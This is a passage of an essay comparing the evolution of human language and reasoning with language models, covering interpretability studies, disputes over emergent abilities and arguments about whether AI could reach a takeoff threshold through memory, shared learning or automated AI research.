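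This no longer describes what models can do. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it with computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*,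 2026). The conjecture had been open until then, so Claude can't have copied a proof from its training text.

A model can help to prove a famous theorem and still misread a picture that most people would find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Occasional slips could explain much of this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time has only an 86% chance of being right five times in a row. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

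### What further training added

Predicting text is only part of how models became this good at reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) describes a later stage of training that rewards correct answers on reasoning tasks. A model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a coding task. Training then adjusts the network to make the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, not on whether it resembles human writing.

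This supports part of what Mahowald and colleagues said, because fluency wasn't enough and special training helped. Checking the Riemann proof also took an outside tool, Lean. But predicting text must first bring the model close enough to good reasoning for the later training to improve it. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of at least one success in its next 100, which gives the training something to reward. If it succeeds once in a million, that chance is about 0.01%. It is hard to say how much each stage contributed to the Riemann proof.

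GPT-2 writes mostly grammatical English, but in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), it did no better than chance on reasoning tasks that larger models could solve. Competence in language therefore does not automatically bring general cognition. But the larger models had more text, more parameters and more kinds of training, so this comparison can't show which of these differences explains their better reasoning.

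### Do models keep language and reasoning apart?

Han and colleagues also looked inside six of the larger models. They used 46 tasks covering language and three kinds of reasoning: formal, physical and social. Each task contained pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They gave every artificial neuron a score:

score = (activity on one problem − activity on the other) × (effect of the neuron's activity on the answer)

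Han and colleagues gave a neuron a high score if it responded to the difference between two problems and the answer depended on that neuron. They then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The overlap averaged 12.9% for two tasks of the same kind and 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. When they disrupted the top neurons for a language task, accuracy fell by 20.4% on other language tasks but by less than 0.5% on reasoning tasks.

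Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found a similar division in five models. Much the same part of a network calculated 2 × 1 + 3 whether the problem was in digits or words, but a different part wrote out the problem in words without calculating the answer. The models also used largely separate parts to find the innermost phrase of a sentence and the first step of a calculation, although both tasks depend on how the words or numbers are grouped. Varley and colleagues had raised the question of whether sentences and arithmetic share one system for building structure. In these models they mostly don't, although a brain might work differently.

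These results are striking because nobody designed the networks to be divided this way. Han and colleagues suggest that keeping different computations apart prevents them from interfering with each other, in brains and models alike. But their method can miss what language contributes to reasoning. Both problems in a pair require the model to understand the same instructions, so neurons that contribute equally to understanding them in both cases get a low score. The neurons they disrupted distinguish *the key is* from *the keys are*, and it isn't surprising that models can do arithmetic without them. The brain scans that compare easy and hard arguments have the same limitation.

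A division between language and reasoning in a trained model also doesn't show how the model acquired each ability. The two could use separate neurons even if the model learned to reason entirely from sentences.

### Why a model isn't an ape that gained syntax

Models that learned mainly from text can now do advanced mathematics, but this does not show that language made our ancestors intelligent, because the text contains far more than grammar. It includes worked sums, proofs, plans, arguments and stories about people who hold false beliefs, all written by people who could already think. A model that learns long division from thousands of explanations shows that language can convey long division, but not that someone with syntax and no explanations would have invented it.

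Large language models are better evidence for what language does for culture than for what it does for an individual mind. They show that an enormous amount of human knowledge, including ways of reasoning, can pass through text to a learner with no childhood and no body. The first people with syntax had no text to learn from, only what their neighbours could tell them. On Berwick and Chomsky's account, the very first had nobody to talk to who also had syntax.

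Humans and language models also acquired their abilities in a different order. Our ancestors could see, move, remember places and deal with each other long before they had language. Syntax, whether it came suddenly or gradually, was added to a mind that already worked. A language model starts with random settings and learns grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning from the same text at the same time. It is never a capable thinker without syntax, so we can't compare its thinking before and after it learns syntax. It is weak at visual perception, which any ape needs to find food, as we might expect of a system that began with text.

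### What a cleaner experiment would need

A better test would start with artificial agents that can see, move, remember and pursue goals in a simulated world, and that have never met human text or any other product of human thought. Researchers would then make copies of these agents and give each group a different addition:

- Extra network capacity, but no signals
- Signals that the agents can't combine
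- Signals that they can combine into flat strings
- Signals that they can combine into phrases inside phrases

All the groups would need the same amount of training and would face new problems that can be understood without language. If the last group planned better even when its members had never communicated, this would support the idea that syntax first helped individuals to think. If it did better only when agents could teach each other or work together, this would support the social accounts. Researchers could also vary how many layers of phrases the agents can handle, to see whether the benefit rises steadily or jumps.

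Some of the techniques already exist. Yang and colleagues first trained models on meaningless sequences of nested brackets, to encourage them to track hierarchical structure before training them on English. This improved the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help with the four difficult rules. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another kind of structural training, after which models learned natural language more easily than impossible languages. But both experiments then used human text, so neither could separate the effects of syntax from the effects of the knowledge people have expressed with it.

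Even agents trained without human text would differ from apes, and the result would depend on the world the researchers built. In a world with only a few objects and actions, as in Plotkin and Nowak's model, the agents might have too little to say or plan for phrases to be worth using.

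## Whether AI could cross a comparable threshold

Predictions that AI will suddenly become far more capable often rest on a comparison with human evolution. Human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains and are only three or four times as large, yet only humans have built wheels or walked on the Moon. If a modest change in brains had such a large effect, a modest change in AI might too.

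Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, using uranium to show how a smooth change can have an abrupt effect. They admit that nobody knows which change took humans over the threshold. Perhaps it was the ability to communicate, the abstract concepts that made communication worthwhile, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at once. So nobody can tell how far AI is from a similar point.

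They also concede that language itself may not be a threshold for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of language from the start. This weakens the comparison more than they acknowledge. If language was the decisive step for humans, AI has already taken it, and human history gives little reason to expect another. Their argument therefore holds only if language alone was not enough for humans. Either the decisive ability was something else, or language had to be combined with something AI still lacks, such as long-term memory.

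The difference in brain size between chimpanzees and humans doesn't help to locate a threshold either. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released four years later. That growth equals five or six successive increases, each by the ratio of human to chimpanzee brain size. Parameters aren't neurons, so it is hard to say which of these increases, if any, resembles the one in our ancestors.

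### What evolution was selecting for

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicts a "slow takeoff" that is slow only by comparison. He expects the economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a longer 2018 essay in which Christiano revisits older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson.

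Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the world before very powerful AI arrives, mainly because a worse version of an invention is easier to build and usually almost as useful. He thinks the best argument against this is that chimpanzees seem to be a slightly worse version of humans but are far less useful. But evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology. It favours whatever helps individuals to reproduce now, and an individual gains little from passing knowledge to the next generation. Developers select AI for usefulness throughout its development, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would already be very useful.

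This argument assumes that language and culture would have helped our ancestors' groups long before selection on individuals favoured them. Laland's theory gives some reason to doubt this, because a parent who teaches a child already benefits in evolutionary terms. If Merge helped a lone thinker, as Berwick and Chomsky believe, individuals would have benefited from syntax immediately. The late arrival of syntax would then need another explanation, such as a rare mutation.

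Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replies to Christiano in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* with three possible reasons why no other species has developed advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching. He gives a rough probability that each is the most important.

| Reason | Probability | What it would suggest about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| These skills are of little use without near-human memory, reasoning and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly even if developers always aim for it |
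| They would be useful, but selection doesn't directly favour them | 45% | Christiano's explanation is right |
| They are too complex to evolve without those other abilities | 15% | Important skills could appear quickly once the others are in place |

Ngo supports the first reason by arguing that copying accuracy affects the length of a chain of learners. A better argument is that each skilled person must produce more than one other skilled person, because only this requirement creates a true threshold.

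Ngo also doubts that developers will always find simple ways to make AI more useful. For example, the field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published the book *Perceptrons*. Training determines most of a network's details, so developers understand their systems less well than other engineers understand theirs, which is a good reason to expect some surprises. But Christiano's argument only requires developers to keep choosing the most useful systems, not to be especially clever. Ngo says writing the essay moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

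### A store of lost learning

The cultural intelligence hypothesis gives another reason to think that AI won't repeat the human leap. Our ancestors once had little skill at learning from others and little knowledge worth learning, and each shortage helped to preserve the other. This problem never arose for language models, because a huge store of human writing existed before anyone trained them.

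This argument assumes that language mattered mainly because it gave people access to what others knew. Some people could still reason after losing their grammar, which fits this assumption but doesn't prove it. Even with access to this knowledge, a model might need some further ability to use it well. AI could also eventually contribute new knowledge of its own.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, tries to estimate how much difference culture made. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Pope argues that in most animals, all of this learning is lost when the individual dies. If culture saved even one ten-thousandth of it, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers don't train a model for billions of steps only to discard it after making one small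 change to the design, so they can't get a comparable speedup by preserving lost learning.

The figure of 100,000 is very rough. It assumes that an adjustment in a brain is worth at least as much as a step of evolution, and that people mostly learn different things, though every child relearns how to walk. Pope also assumes that almost no learning was passed on before language or culture. But chimpanzees and even bumblebees pass on some of what they learn. If animals could already do this, and passing on more was so valuable, it is odd that they didn't evolve to pass on much more.

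Perhaps these older channels could pass on a way of cracking nuts but not general knowledge about the world, in which case language still made the difference. Or perhaps culture became able to sustain itself and improve, which then led to discoveries that no individual would have made alone. Researchers can't rule out a similar event in AI without knowing which of these happened. AI systems also lose some of what they learn, because a model that works out something new in one conversation has no trace of it in the next unless someone saves a record of it or uses it for training.

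Vinding argues more generally in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that going from no symbolic language to some can happen only once. The same is true of the first technology that people improved over generations. This is right, but a tipping point doesn't have to start from zero, since a population that already has many skills can still go from losing them to accumulating them.

### Sudden abilities and strict marking

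Language models seemed at first to provide direct evidence of thresholds. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and performance rose sharply at that size. On a test of word meaning, even the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause, but a later model with a similar design succeeded at 540 billion parameters.

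In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, its chance of getting all L digits right is

p^L

The table shows what happens with ten-digit answers.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
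| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Each row has about one fewer wrong digit than the row above. But researchers who accept only perfect answers see almost no progress at first and then a jump from 11% to 90% in two steps. A short test makes the change look even more sudden. With 50 questions, a model that gets 60% of digits right has a 74% chance of getting no complete answer right, so it may seem to have no ability.

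Scores on multiple-choice questions can change even more abruptly. If a model picks whichever of two answers it gives the higher probability, its score on a question goes from zero to one when the probability of the correct answer rises from 49% to 51%.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under exact-answer or multiple-choice marking. When they counted wrong digits in GPT-3's arithmetic instead, progress looked smooth. Wei and colleagues had already noted that strict marking could hide gradual progress, but said this didn't explain when the marks would start to rise.

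A jump in scores can matter even if strict marking produces it. If a calculation is useful only when every digit is right, its usefulness jumps when the score does. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this kind of threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument counts against a sudden change inside the model, but not against sudden consequences.

### What later studies found

Counting wrong digits has its own problems, since it can make a large error look small. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. The answer 2724 has only one wrong digit but is 7,000 too low.

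Berti and colleagues also describe studies in which performance still jumped when it was scored more gradually. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On some tests the models stayed near chance until their average error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then improved quickly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that gradual measures "cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time.

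However, Sun and Wang found no sharp transitions when they analysed thousands of models on twelve tests. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other results, because pooling so many models could hide jumps that happen at different model sizes.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a way both sides could be right. They trained small networks hundreds of times, from different random starting points, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successes rose gradually as the networks grew, but someone who trained only one network of each size could see a sudden jump. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error.

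Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. In one series, no network with fewer than three layers succeeded, but some runs with three layers did very well. Most runs did not succeed until the networks were larger, so a single series could show a jump well after the ability first became possible.

Researchers found a similar split when they reset part of a language model 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With 5% questions, most copies failed to answer in the required format. With 10%, some copies succeeded and others failed, forming two distinct groups. With more than 20%, all of them succeeded. But many of the successful copies chose the right answer little more often than if they had guessed, so the experiment mostly shows a jump in learning the format.

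This matters for the comparison with humans because human evolution is also a single run. Even if the chance of developing language had risen gradually across many lineages, our history would show only the one that succeeded.

In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before claiming a sudden jump in ability, including giving partial credit, separating easy questions from hard ones and looking for earlier changes inside the network. The same checks would help assess the three most common candidates for a future threshold in AI.

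### Memory that lasts

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that poor long-term memory may be holding AI back in a way it never held back humans. A better memory would help, but it would not automatically produce a tipping point. If a system learns ten skills a month and forgets 10% of what it knows each month, it levels off at about 100 skills. Halving the forgetting rate only doubles that to about 200.

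A tipping point could appear if an AI system's skills helped it learn more skills. Suppose it starts with 100 skills. Each month it forgets 10% of its current skills, but its skills also help it learn 9% more. After ten years it has about 30. If it learns 11% instead, it has about 330 and is still improving.

Some systems do adapt after training. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model (a system that predicts the results of actions) that Ying Wang and colleagues designed to adjust while planning. For example, it can respond when an object is lighter than expected. This is a step towards learning on the job, but adjusting to a surprise is very different from building up skills over months.

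Yudkowsky and Soares also mention that METR, an organisation that tests AI, has found roughly exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Long tasks require a system to keep track of its work, but it can do this with notes and be no more skilled when it starts the next task.

A better test would give a long series of new but related tasks to one copy of a system and to other copies that researchers reset each day. If the first copy did increasingly better than the others, its learning would be accumulating. Crossing a threshold would mean that a slight improvement in memory turned learning that levels off into learning that keeps speeding up.

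### Copies that share what they learn

People have to teach each skill again in every generation, but developers can copy a trained network exactly. For the skills a network learned in training, AI is already far beyond any threshold of copying accuracy that language might have helped humans cross.

Once the copies separate, it is harder for them to share what each one learns. One copy can write an explanation for the others, but then it has to put the skill into words, as people often do when they teach each other. Combining the changes to their networks directly would avoid this, but training a network on something new can damage its earlier abilities.

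If 1,000 copies of an AI each learned a different skill every day and could share them all, each copy would gain 1,000 skills a day instead of one. This thousandfold increase in speed would become a tipping point only if the shared skills led to further discoveries faster than errors and forgetting destroyed them.

Berti and colleagues describe groups of AI agents that develop shared conventions without being instructed to, and in which a minority can change what the group does. These results show that agents influence each other, but agreeing on a convention is much easier than passing on a difficult skill. To test whether agents can pass on skills, researchers would need to teach one copy of a model something new, then measure how well the other copies can do it and whether they have lost older skills. The strongest evidence of a threshold would be a group that kept improving over many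 rounds of sharing while a group that shared slightly less accurately did not.

### AI that does AI research

The most plausible candidate is AI that helps build better AI, because each improved system can help build the next. Pope, who rejects the comparison with evolution, still thinks this could produce a fast takeoff. He expects progress to accelerate sharply around the time AI contributes more to research than people do, though in a smaller leap than the one culture gave humans.

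AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. But its share of the work is a poor measure of how much it speeds up progress. If AI does a fraction a of the work in almost no time, and people take as long as before over the rest, research becomes at most

1 / (1 − a)

times as fast. This is a factor of 2 when AI does half the work, 10 when it does 90% and 100 when it does 99%. On these assumptions, the steepest rise comes when people have almost nothing left to do, not when AI overtakes them.

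Other delays could prevent that rise. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can do original research when a computer can check every step. But testing an idea for better AI often means training a network, which takes time and chips no matter how quickly the idea was produced. If such delays make up a fifth of the original research time and AI can't shorten them, research can never become more than five times as fast.

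Faster research would become a runaway process only if each improvement led to more than one further improvement of the same size, just as a chain reaction in uranium grows only if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron. The number of further improvements may fall as easy ones run out.

Christiano argues that weaker AI should be able to improve itself too, though more slowly. If so, laboratories should see the effect of each improvement grow before r reaches 1. They would have much less warning if a single new model raised r from 0.5 to 1.1.

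To measure whether AI had crossed such a threshold, researchers would have to separate the effect of research done by AI from the effect of extra chips and staff, which can speed up progress even if improvements in AI don't speed up later ones. Crossing the threshold would mean that, with the same chips and staff, each round of improvement took less time than the one before.
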